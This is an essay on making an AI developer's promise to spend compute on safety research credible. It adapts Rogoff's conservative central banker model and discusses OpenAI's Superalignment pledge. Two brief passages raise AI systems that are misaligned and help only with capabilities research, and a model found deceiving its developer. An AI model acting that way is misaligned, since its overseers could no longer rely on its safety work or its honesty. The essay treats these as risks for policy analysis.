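# Giving an independent, safety-weighted authority control over an AI developer's research allocation

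## Why a promise to shift research toward safety may not be kept

An AI developer has a limited number of computer chips and researchers, and somebody inside the company decides what they work on. The work includes capabilities research, meant to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research, meant to make them reliable, controllable and secure. The large developers say they will put much of the new AI labour into safety as AI systems take over more of the research.

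A promise to shift research toward safety is much easier to make than to keep when the time comes. Economists have studied promises like this since the 1970s, mostly in connection with inflation. One of their remedies was to give the decision to an official who cares more about the long-run goal than society does. The same remedy could in principle apply to AI research, with an independent person or body deciding how much of the research goes to safety.

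### Compute and crunch time

"Compute" means processing power, which in practice is time on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that a developer owns or rents. Developers use research compute to train new models and to run the experiments that come before a big training run, and inference compute to run finished models for customers. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on other research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. For Anthropic in 2025, its estimate is about $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. Spending has grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

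A promise to devote a percentage of compute to safety is unclear unless it specifies which compute it covers. On the 2025 figures, a fifth of Anthropic's research compute would have cost about $0.8 billion, while a fifth of its research and inference compute together would have cost about $1.4 billion. Some of the capacity that serves customers sits with cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cautions that the developer may lack the control to reassign it to research. The measure to watch is therefore the safety share, which is the fraction of a developer's research compute and AI research labour that goes to safety research. This includes AI labour because an AI researcher is a program running on chips, and chips running it on one problem are unavailable for another.

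Crunch time is the period in which AI systems do much of AI research and progress may speed up sharply. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025 that progress people expected to take ten to thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months.

Some of this AI labour already exists. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays of AI-agent labour for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for the whole industry to slow down. An agent's workday may not be worth the same as a person's, so the figure is not proof that crunch time has arrived.

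### The plan the developers share

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that in the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, AI systems take on more of the safety work as they improve. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes an early and explicit version of this plan. The company wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a human researcher in alignment, the branch of safety research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. It would then run that system on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align stronger ones. Before relying on the automated researcher, OpenAI meant to use AI to help grade work too difficult for people to grade, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

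This sounds circular, and Cotra grants that it depends on some luck. For perhaps six months or a year, AI systems would have to be good enough to transform safety research but not yet too powerful to control. They would also have to be good at safety work, not only at making better AI. She is still fairly optimistic because people have often used a technology to contain the problems it caused, as when police adopted cars after criminals did.

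When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked how the plan would most likely fail, she said that the companies would just not do it on any scale. She said that they call it their plan but make no quantitative claims about what fraction of their AI or human labour will go to safety at that stage, and that they will be under tremendous pressure from competitors. She guessed that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very smart people might put 100 of them on safety. She also thought it possible that alignment would turn out to be incredibly hard, which was the answer Wiblin had expected.

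She offered that as a guess. But 100 may be more than the company had on safety before, in which case its managers could truthfully report that they had expanded safety research while the safety share was a tenth of one percent.

Cotra also doubted that a large corporation can do anything so abruptly. She would prefer that the share going to safety rise on a schedule beforehand, so that the final increase is small.

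### Time inconsistency

A company could sincerely plan to shift research toward safety and still not do it. Economists call this general problem time inconsistency, which occurs when a plan that is best for the planner when announced is no longer best when it is time to carry it out.

A teacher might announce a final exam so that the class will study. By the morning of the exam, the class has studied. Holding the exam would now only give the students a nervous few hours and the teacher a weekend of marking, so cancelling it looks best for everybody. The teacher has the same values and information as before, but no longer needs the exam to make the students study. Next year's students don't study, because they have heard that the exam was cancelled.

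Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this a central idea in economics with their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They argued that even a well-intentioned, well-informed government can do worse by using discretion (choosing what looks best at the time, unbound by earlier promises) than by following a fixed rule, because people foresee its later choices and act on them now. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and it can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once houses are built, defending them is sensible, so people who foresee this build anyway. The government lacks commitment, the ability to bind its later choice in advance.

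A promise about the safety share is similar. The developer gets much of the benefit early, as safety-minded researchers take jobs there and politicians and the public worry less. But it has to keep the promise at crunch time, when moving chips to safety research means taking them from capabilities research just as that research is most valuable to the developer.

The developer's case differs from the exam because the developer may learn something in the meantime. If alignment proves easier than people feared, spending less on it than planned could be right. But a developer tempted to break its promise has an incentive to conclude that alignment is easier even if it is not, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that conclusion is correct.

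### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Leike commented on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

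Nearly everyone who later repeated OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power left out the words "secured to date". Those words fixed the base at July 2023 and excluded every chip that OpenAI would acquire later. It was also unclear whether chips on order counted as secured, and OpenAI set no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth.

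How much this matters depends on growth. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year. Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer has 100 units of compute in the first year of a pledge like this and that the amount then triples annually. The pledge comes to the following shares of all the compute the developer has in each year:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
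|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On any of these readings, the developer could keep its promise as worded and still devote less than 1% of its compute to the problem in the final year.

The half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn said the team never got close to 20% under any interpretation of the promise. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below the promised level. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra GPU time, called "flex" compute, but the leadership routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. Neither they nor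 the company responded to Kahn's requests for comment. The team published one set of experiments in December 2023, on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Most of these sources thought the shortage grew worse after November 2023. That month Sutskever, a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman came back, and Sutskever never returned to work. The team had lost the one person with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its allocation. Another source, however, told Kahn that the problems had been there from the beginning.

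Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them and disbanding the team less than a year into its planned four. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports that the company described this as folding them into its broader research arm.

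Kahn's sources were anonymous and gave no figure for what the team received. But Leike, writing under his own name, also reported the shortage.

In July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to put 20% of its computing resources into safety research and, if not, what the real percentage was (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company stood by the promise, NDTV reported. He added that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. On 1 August, Altman also posted that OpenAI was committed to putting at least 20% of its computing resources into safety efforts across the company.

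This is partly right, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had promised the compute to one problem, the alignment of superintelligent systems, and described its work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional to that. Altman's wording could cover all of this work. A company that uses the broader definition can greatly increase its safety share by relabelling existing work. OpenAI also has until July 2027 to deliver, so nobody can yet say that it has broken the literal promise.

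The case is only suggestive evidence of time inconsistency. If the shortage was there from the start, the leadership may never have had a firm plan to depart from. It may also have sincerely changed its mind. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by arguing for rigorous testing and tight feedback loops, which Kahn interpreted as a turn away from theoretical work on future systems and toward testing the models then in development. But the leadership did decide afresh each quarter how to divide the compute, and nothing it had announced in July 2023 bound it. The stakes were also modest compared with those of crunch time, when choosing safety would mean giving up far more money and power.

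OpenAI's 20% pledge applies to a stock of chips from 2023 and has no bearing on how a developer will divide its AI labour once AI does the research. Wiblin wrote in introducing the Cotra interview that none of the major companies had made a quantitative commitment about that division. A new pledge could specify what the percentage is a share of, set a schedule and define what counts as safety research. That would make a breach visible, but the people who made the pledge would still decide, at crunch time, whether to keep it.

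The proposal is for an AI developer to hand control of the safety share of its research, before crunch time, to a safety-weighted authority. This is a person or body that values safety more than the developer will when the time comes, and that stands to gain less from speed. The economist Kenneth Rogoff made a similar suggestion for monetary policy in 1985, that society appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

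## How the conservative central banker works

During the 1970s many governments repeatedly promised to bring inflation down, but it stayed high. Oil prices were part of the reason, and perhaps incompetence was too. Time inconsistency is another explanation, and Rogoff's central banker is a remedy for it.

The argument needs only two equations. The version below is close to the one in Walsh's *Monetary Theory and Policy* (2017), a graduate textbook, but leaves out the random errors in a central bank's control of inflation.

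### Wages come first

Firms and workers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be, so they have to guess. If prices then rise faster than they guessed, the agreed wages buy less than both sides had planned. Labour is cheap, and firms hire more people and produce more. If prices rise more slowly than they guessed, labour is expensive and firms cut back. In symbols:

y = a(π − πᵉ) + ε

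Here y is output measured from its normal level, so y = 0 is an ordinary year. Inflation is π, and πᵉ is the inflation that wage setters expected. The extra output from each point of unexpected inflation is a. The last term, ε, is a random shock that averages zero over many years. A jump in the oil price makes it negative, and a good harvest makes it positive.

Only unexpected inflation affects output. If everyone expects 10% inflation and gets it, wages already allow for it and firms have no reason to hire more workers.

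The second equation is society's loss, a score for how bad the year was:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

The best inflation rate is zero, and the best level of output is k. Because the misses are squared, missing a target by two points is four times as bad as missing it by one. The weight λ measures how much society cares about output compared with inflation. The factors of one half are there only to simplify the algebra.

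The problem comes from k, the extra output that the government wants above normal. If k were zero, the government would have no reason to surprise anyone. There are two reasons it might want extra output, and the algebra is the same for both. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, argue that normal output is too low because income tax and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society as a whole. Walsh adds that politicians like a boom because it helps them get re-elected.

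The order of events matters a great deal. Wage setters fix πᵉ. Then the shock arrives. The central bank sees it and chooses inflation while wages are still stuck where they were. (A real central bank chooses an interest rate or the growth of the money supply, but Barro and Gordon pretend that it picks inflation directly, and little depends on this.)

### Inflation with nothing to show for it

Suppose that the central bank shares society's loss exactly and has discretion. How much inflation does it choose once wages are in place?

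Imagine that it raises inflation by a tiny amount d. The inflation part of the loss goes from ½π² to ½(π + d)², an increase of πd plus ½d². Since d is tiny, ½d² is small enough to ignore, and the cost is πd. Meanwhile output rises by ad, which narrows the gap between y and k. The same arithmetic puts the benefit at λa(k − y)d. The bank goes on adding inflation for as long as the benefit exceeds the cost, and stops when they are equal:

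π = λa(k − y)

Now take averages. Wage setters can work out this rule as well as the bank can, so on average they guess correctly. Economists call this rational expectations. It doesn't require anyone to foresee the shocks, only that people do not make the same mistake year after year. If wage setters are right on average, the surprise π − πᵉ averages zero. The shock averages zero too, so output averages zero, its normal level. Putting y = 0 into the rule gives:

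average π = λak

On average, the bank's attempt to push output up to k does not raise output and only produces inflation of λak, which is called the inflation bias.

For example, if a, λ and k all equal 1 and we leave out shocks for now, the bank's rule becomes π = 1 − y. Since y = π − πᵉ, the bank will choose π = ½(1 + πᵉ).

Suppose the bank promises zero inflation and wage setters believe it. If the bank keeps its promise, output is one point short of the target and the loss is 0.5. If it allows inflation of ½ instead, output rises to ½ and the loss is only 0.25. So the bank breaks its promise, which is the right choice by society's own measure. But once wage setters learn to expect inflation of ½, the bank will choose ¾, and once they expect ¾, it will choose ⅞. Expected and actual inflation match only at 1. Output is then back to normal and the loss is 1, twice what it would be if the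 bank could keep its promise.

The bank can't just stop at that point. If wage setters expect inflation of 1 and the bank delivers zero, output falls a point below normal and the loss is 2. A single union can't help by guessing low either, because one union is too small to change what the bank does, and its members would end up with less pay.

Kydland and Prescott made this argument with a diagram, for unemployment rather than output. They found that discretion leads to excessive inflation with unemployment no lower than it would be under stable prices. They noted that this result can arise even when a policymaker weighs the effects of each decision on the whole future, because nothing makes later policymakers consider how people's forecasts of their choices affect decisions today.

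Barro and Gordon then used a squared loss much like the one above and solved for the inflation people would expect. In their version, a higher normal rate of unemployment leads to more inflation because the government has more to gain from a surprise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences pointed out in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to Kydland and Prescott's Nobel prize, that, as a result, policymakers who care a great deal about unemployment and little about inflation get more inflation than tougher policymakers do, and no less unemployment.

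### A banker with a different weight

The bias is λ times a times k. A government would find it hard to change a, which depends on how wages work, or k, which comes from taxes or politics. But it can change λ by putting someone else in charge.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the model, this banker's weight on output is λ′, which is smaller than society's weight, λ. The banker still has discretion, so the earlier derivation applies with λ′ in place of λ, and average inflation is λ′ak.

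Average output is still normal, because wage setters know the central banker's priorities and still predict inflation correctly on average. So far the appointment appears to have no downside, which would suggest choosing somebody who doesn't care about output at all.

But there are also shocks. The banker's rule is π = λ′a(k − y), and wage setters expect λ′ak. Subtract one from the other and the surprise is π − πᵉ = −λ′ay. Put that into the output equation:

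y = −λ′a²y + ε

and so

y = ε / (1 + λ′a²)

A banker with a large λ′ offsets much of the shock by allowing more inflation in bad years and less in good ones, while a banker with λ′ = 0 lets the whole shock affect output.

If a = λ = k = 1 as before and an oil shock of −2 hits, a banker who weights output as society does lets inflation rise from its usual 1 to 2 and output fall one point below normal, for a loss of 4. A banker who ignores output holds inflation at zero and lets output fall two points, for a loss of 4.5. In a year with no shock, their losses are 1 and 0.5, respectively. Which banker is better overall depends on how frequent and severe the bad years are.

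To compare them over many years, suppose that the shock has a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the average, so it measures how widely something swings. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, which splits society's expected loss into three parts:

- ½λ′², from average inflation;
- ½(1 + λ′²)/(1 + λ′)², from the swings in inflation and output that shocks cause;
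- 0.5, because average output is always one point short of the target, whoever is in charge.

The table gives the result for several possible bankers. Losses are calculated using society's weight of 1 on output, not the banker's own weight.

| Banker's weight on output (λ′) | Average inflation | Part of a shock that reaches output | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total expected loss |
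|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (society's own) | 1 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.903 |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 76% | 0.048 | 0.319 | 0.867 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 91% | 0.005 | 0.417 | 0.922 |
| 0 (ignores output) | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Even a banker who ignores output does better than one who shares society's preferences. The best banker is between the two and gives output a weight of about 0.31, which results in an expected loss of about 0.87.

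Society could do better still if the central bank were able to bind itself to an ideal rule, one that kept average inflation at zero but responded to shocks just as society would like. In this example, that rule would lower the expected loss to 0.75. The best banker gets society about three quarters of the way from 1.25 to 0.75 without anyone having to write the rule down.

In a December 1986 conference paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff argued that no one drafting a monetary policy rule could plan for every kind of shock, and that a vague exception for emergencies would invite abuse. A rule simple enough to enforce can also go badly wrong. Milton Friedman wanted the US constitution to fix the growth rate of the money supply. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) called this a mistake, because Friedman had not foreseen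 that changes in payment systems would make the demand for money unstable. In the example, a law requiring zero inflation every year without exception would give an expected loss of 1.00, the same as under the banker who ignores output.

### Large but finite

Rogoff proved in his 1985 paper that a compromise like this is always best in the model. The ideal banker "places a large, but finite, weight on inflation". Walsh writes the banker's weight on inflation as 1 + δ, where society's is 1, so that λ′ = λ/(1 + δ). The best δ is then greater than zero but finite. In the worked example it is about 2.24, so the banker cares a little over three times as much about inflation, relative to output, as society does.

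Lowering a banker's weight slightly, from society's own 1 to 0.9, reduces the loss from average inflation from 0.500 to 0.405. It raises the loss from shocks only from 0.250 to 0.251, because a banker with a weight of 1 already responds to shocks as society wants, and a small departure from the best response adds very little loss. Society is therefore always better off appointing someone at least slightly tougher than itself.

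At the other extreme is a banker who ignores output. Raising this banker's weight on output from 0 to 0.1 raises average inflation to 0.1, but inflation that low adds only 0.005 to the loss. The loss from shocks falls from 0.500 to 0.417. It is always better to leave the banker some concern for output.

The best weight is where these two effects balance. Walsh derives a general condition for it. When a, λ and k are all 1 and the shock has a variance of σ², the condition reduces to:

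λ′(1 + λ′)³ = σ²(1 − λ′)

As λ′ goes from 0 to 1, the left side rises from zero and the right side falls to zero, so they must cross in between. With σ² = 1, they cross at about λ′ = 0.31.

The equation also implies that bigger shocks call for a less conservative banker. Appointing the toughest person available is a mistake in this model, and a larger one when shocks are bigger. If the variance of the shocks were 4 instead of 1, the best weight on output would be about 0.53. A banker who ignored output would then produce an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 2.0 for a banker with society's own weight.

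Rogoff's 1986 paper gives the example of a country preparing for war, which may need money urgently. One way to get it is a burst of unexpected inflation, which shrinks the real value of government debt. A central banker who cares only about inflation would refuse. That could do great harm, even though the same stubbornness makes the banker useful in normal times.

The compromise also leaves some inflation bias, so average inflation in the worked example is 0.31 rather than zero. In his 2021 paper, Rogoff describes the remaining bias as modest and accepts it in exchange for leaving the banker room to respond. Whether society has to accept it is disputed, and later economists designed contracts, targets and override clauses to reduce it.

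Walsh reports a large literature finding that, at least among industrialised economies, countries with more independent central banks have had lower average inflation. That fits the model, although countries whose citizens particularly dislike inflation may be the ones that create independent central banks. The model also implies that output should vary more where central banks are more independent, because their central bankers do less to offset shocks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers looked for this effect in 1993 and did not find it.

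This could mean that the drawbacks of a conservative banker are small in practice. But the studies measured independence, not λ′, and a central bank can be fully independent under a governor who cares as much about output as anyone else does. I am more comfortable with the model's account of average inflation than with any particular estimate of the drawbacks of lowering it, because two equations leave out most of a real economy.

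### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that wage setters know the banker's preferences. Suppose instead that the government appoints the ideal banker, with a weight of 0.31, but wage setters think the banker shares society's preferences and expect inflation of 1. Inflation then averages about 0.47, far below what wages allowed for, so output averages about 0.53 below normal. Society's expected loss is about 1.60, compared with 1.25 without the appointment. Wage setters would presumably learn the banker's preferences eventually, but only after a recession.

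The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected in 1985 that the public can never be certain of a central banker's preferences. Rogoff answered that it doesn't need to be. The public can learn something from a candidate's career, past statements and friends (whether they are other bankers, for instance), and can sort candidates into groups that are more or less likely to be tough on inflation. Robert Barro found in a 1986 model with this uncertainty that society still gains, on average, by appointing someone it thinks can probably commit to low inflation. This answer seems fair but incomplete. A conservative banker helps by lowering expected inflation, so one whose toughness nobody believes in is a poor choice at first.

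The appointment also has to hold, even though the government would gain by replacing the banker once wage setters had settled on low expectations.

Finally, the banker has to see the shock before choosing inflation and while wages are still fixed. If the banker knows no more about the shock than the wage setters do, the whole shock reaches output no matter who is in charge. In the worked example the expected loss becomes 1 + ½λ′², which is lowest when λ′ is zero. There is then no reason for the banker to keep any concern for output, and society may as well write zero inflation into law. The banker is better than a fixed rule only because the banker can act in time on information that the people who wrote the rule did not have.

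## The same logic applied to compute for safety research

A version of Rogoff's model can show what an AI developer would gain by letting an independent authority decide how much of its compute goes to safety research, and how strict that authority should be.

No published work appears to contain such a model, so the one below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Two works come close. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) uses the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as an example for AI developers' safety teams. Caputo suggests protecting the teams' members from dismissal and paying them from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth, but he has no formal model and doesn't discuss how to divide compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) has a formal model of that division, but the developer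 in it "has no private objective" and does whatever a regulator orders, so it is never tempted to break a promise.

### Who acts early on the promise

Several groups are in the position of the wage setters, because they have to act on a forecast of a developer's safety share.

Safety researchers who join a developer because they expect it to spend heavily on safety bring it their skills and some of their good reputation. They can leave if it disappoints them, and Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by October 2024, less than a year after the company replaced its board. But leaving is a weaker threat at crunch time, because AI systems will then be doing much of the researchers' former work.

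Politicians decide whether to hold back from regulating. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI systems, and Caputo writes that Newsom relied partly on the argument that the industry could regulate itself. A promise about the safety share is only a small part of that argument, so the veto is weak evidence that such promises change politicians' decisions. But if a legislature does hold back, it may later need a year or more to pass a law, and crunch time could be over by then.

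Rival developers may also hold back because they expect others to. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his company's strategy a "race to the top", in which one leading company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the rest. If a rival held back and the others did not, it could move its chips back to capabilities research, but it would not recover the lost months.

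### The developer's payoff

The developer's payoff is

g·sᵉ − ½c(s − θ)²

Here s is the safety share at crunch time (0.2 means 20%), sᵉ is the share that researchers, politicians and rivals expect beforehand, and g is how much their trust is worth to the developer. Once crunch time arrives, the developer will prefer a share of θ (theta), and c is how much the developer loses by departing from it.

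People first form their expectation sᵉ. Then crunch time arrives and the developer learns θ. After that, somebody chooses s. People don't know θ in advance, but they know how likely each value is and who will choose s, so their expectation is correct on average.

If the developer has discretion, it will choose s = θ. By the time it chooses, it has already received any benefit from the trust, so any other share would only make it worse off. Unlike the central bank's choice of inflation, this choice doesn't depend on what people expect.

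Suppose that c = 1, g = 0.1, and θ is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. With discretion, the safety share averages 20%, people expect 20%, and the payoff is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020. For comparison with these shares, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

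The developer could do better if it could commit to a rule in advance. Going one percentage point above θ lowers the payoff by 0.00005, while raising the expected share by a point adds 0.001. Each further point above θ lowers the payoff by more than the last, and after ten points the loss from another exceeds the gain. The best rule is to add ten points to θ, which gives a share of 20% or 40%. People then expect 30% on average, so their trust adds 0.030, the ten extra points subtract 0.005, and the payoff is 0.025.

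But if everyone believed the developer would follow this rule, it could drop the ten extra percentage points at crunch time and get a payoff of 0.030. People who foresee this expect 20%, so the payoff falls back to 0.020.

### An authority with a target of its own

Now suppose that the developer gives the decision to a safety-weighted authority before the others form their expectations. The authority takes the developer's preference at crunch time into account, but it also wants the safety share to be close to a target, S. The weight it puts on that target is ω (omega). It chooses s to make the following as small as possible:

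½c(s − θ)² + ½ω(s − S)²

Raising s by a tiny amount changes the first part at a rate of c(s − θ) and the second at a rate of ω(s − S). At the best choice the two rates add up to zero, so

s = (cθ + ωS) / (c + ω)

This is a weighted average of what the developer prefers and what the authority aims for. If ω is zero, the authority does what the developer would have done, and if ω is very large, it imposes something close to S in all circumstances.

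The table shows the results for a target of 30%.

| Who decides | Share if θ is 10% | Share if θ is 30% | Average share | Value of trust | Average cost of departing from θ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with discretion | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Authority with ω = 1 | 20% | 30% | 25% | 0.0250 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| Authority with ω = 3 | 25% | 30% | 27.5% | 0.0275 | 0.0056 | 0.0219 |
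| Authority that always imposes 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| Developer with full commitment | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.0300 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 |

Delegating to an authority with ω = 1 gives the developer half of what it could gain from full commitment, and no other weight does better when the target is 30%. The table shows the developer's own payoffs, so the developer would choose to delegate even if it cared only about those.

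An authority that always imposes 30% leaves the developer no better off than not delegating. It earns as much trust as full commitment does, but when θ is 10% it diverts twenty percentage points of the research from where the developer wants it. Strictly keeping a public pledge of 30% would give the same result, and no other fixed percentage would do better.

This depends on how uncertain θ is. If the developer knew it would prefer exactly 20% at crunch time, a binding pledge of a fixed 30% would give a payoff of 0.025, as good as full commitment. An authority that can exercise judgement is useful because nobody knows θ in advance.

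The authority can be ambitious as long as it is flexible. One that aimed for 40% with a weight of two thirds would choose 22% or 34%, for a payoff of 0.024, which is better than any authority with a target of 30% can achieve.

### Why the preferred share moves

The developer might prefer a low share at crunch time because safety research can't make good use of more compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports Anthropic as saying that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models. Gan assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety takes no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. On that assumption, doubling safety research's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

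AI labour could have the same problem if the systems are good at making better AI but not at safety work. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this is less of a worry because much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research. She added that developers could use the systems' talent for AI research to make them better at other work. A strict authority might count that effort as capabilities research and forbid it, even though it would make later safety research more productive.

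In a worse case that Cotra also raised, the AI systems are misaligned and deliberately help only with capabilities research. Giving them more safety work would then achieve little. The sensible response would be to slow down, but an authority that controlled only the share of compute for safety research could not order a slowdown.

The preferred share could also be high. If a test showed that a new model had been deceiving its developer, even a developer in a hurry might want to put many more chips and researchers on the problem. A rule setting the share at exactly 30% would then hinder safety work.

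A rival's lead is a more troubling reason for θ to change. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures, including how it divides its compute, to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of progress. The model treats losing ground to a rival like any other loss to the developer. For everyone else, it is a poor reason to do less safety research, unless the rival is much more reckless. A good authority would make allowances when research can't absorb more compute, but would be much less willing to do so because of a race.

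Anthropic has already had to choose between credibility and flexibility. The third version of its safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Both could be right, since circumstances do change, but a commitment is weak if the company that made it also decides when circumstances have changed enough to drop it.

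Gan's results suggest that flexibility may be worth less than the example implies. The regulator in Gan's model has to fix the safety share before knowing how well safety research works, and Gan tested 13 possibilities for how well it works. In the ten where safety research did not also advance capabilities, the probability of catastrophe was within 0.28 percentage points of what it would have been under the best fixed share chosen with full knowledge. If the details matter this little, a fixed pledge might do nearly as well as an authority.

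However, Gan's regulator has a set budget of services that customers can lose, and it tries only to make catastrophe less likely. Unlike a developer, it has no reason to save money on safety research that isn't working. The fixed share also did much worse, by up to 5.9 points in Gan's main case, when safety work advanced capabilities too. This is plausible because making an AI system more reliable often makes it more useful.

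Gan also points out that compute for safety research can come from customers instead of capabilities research. In the baseline, capabilities research gets 50% of all compute, safety research gets 5% and customers get 45%, so safety's share of research compute is about 9%. Moving roughly ten percentage points of all compute from customers to safety raises that share to 23% without delaying capabilities. In Gan's scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, this shift lowers the chance to 58%.

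A developer that mainly fears its rivals might accept this more readily, although it would lose revenue. But according to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that for a company in that position, slowing capabilities research is the cheaper way to fund safety.

### A developer that never valued safety enough

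If nobody rewards the developer for its promise, g is zero. The developer's best plan is then s = θ both before and during crunch time, so there is no time inconsistency. An authority with ω = 1 would reduce the developer's payoff from zero to −0.0025, so the developer would refuse to appoint one.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that race one another and do not bear the full cost if their AI systems turn out to be misaligned. These developers have a reason to move money from safety to performance at every stage. The resulting harm could be great, and some of it would fall on others, like pollution from a factory. The usual remedies for such harm are laws and taxes. Waiting for developers to appoint a strict independent authority themselves is unlikely to work.

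Real developers probably have both problems, which affects how strict the authority should be. Suppose outsiders gain 0.1 per unit of the safety share, the same rate at which the developer gains from trust. If we add their gain to the developer's payoff, discretion gives 0.040, the authority with ω = 1 gives 0.0475, and the one that always imposes 30% gives 0.050. The strictest authority, which was of no use to the developer, is now the best of those with a target of 30%. A developer choosing its own authority will therefore tend to choose one that is too mild for everyone else.

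The squared cost is also the same for a share twenty points too high as for one twenty points too low. Rogoff has argued, in an article on regulating AI, that regulators can correct rules that prove too restrictive, but the consequences of rushing may be impossible to correct. If he is right, that is another reason for a stricter authority than the developer would choose.

From the outside, it is hard to tell which problem a company has. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Amodei called for the industry to slow down while METR was doing its assessment. This doesn't necessarily mean the company went back on its word, because asking everyone to slow down is different from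 promising to do so alone. A company that slowed down alone would bear the whole burden while others shared the benefit, and an authority inside that company would not change this.

### Crunch time may come only once

A central bank sets policy year after year. Rogoff explains that a legislature may complain that its conservative central banker keeps interest rates too high but reappoint the banker anyway, because it wants wage setters to expect low inflation next year. Concern for its reputation may also restrain a central bank without real independence, because if it resists the temptation to inflate now, people will expect less inflation later. Rogoff warns that reputation is fragile even in monetary policy, because it works only if the public happens to settle on helpful expectations.

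A developer that has automated its research no longer needs to attract researchers with promises. At crunch time, it may never have to make such promises again, so it has less reason to keep an inconvenient authority just to show that it keeps its word.

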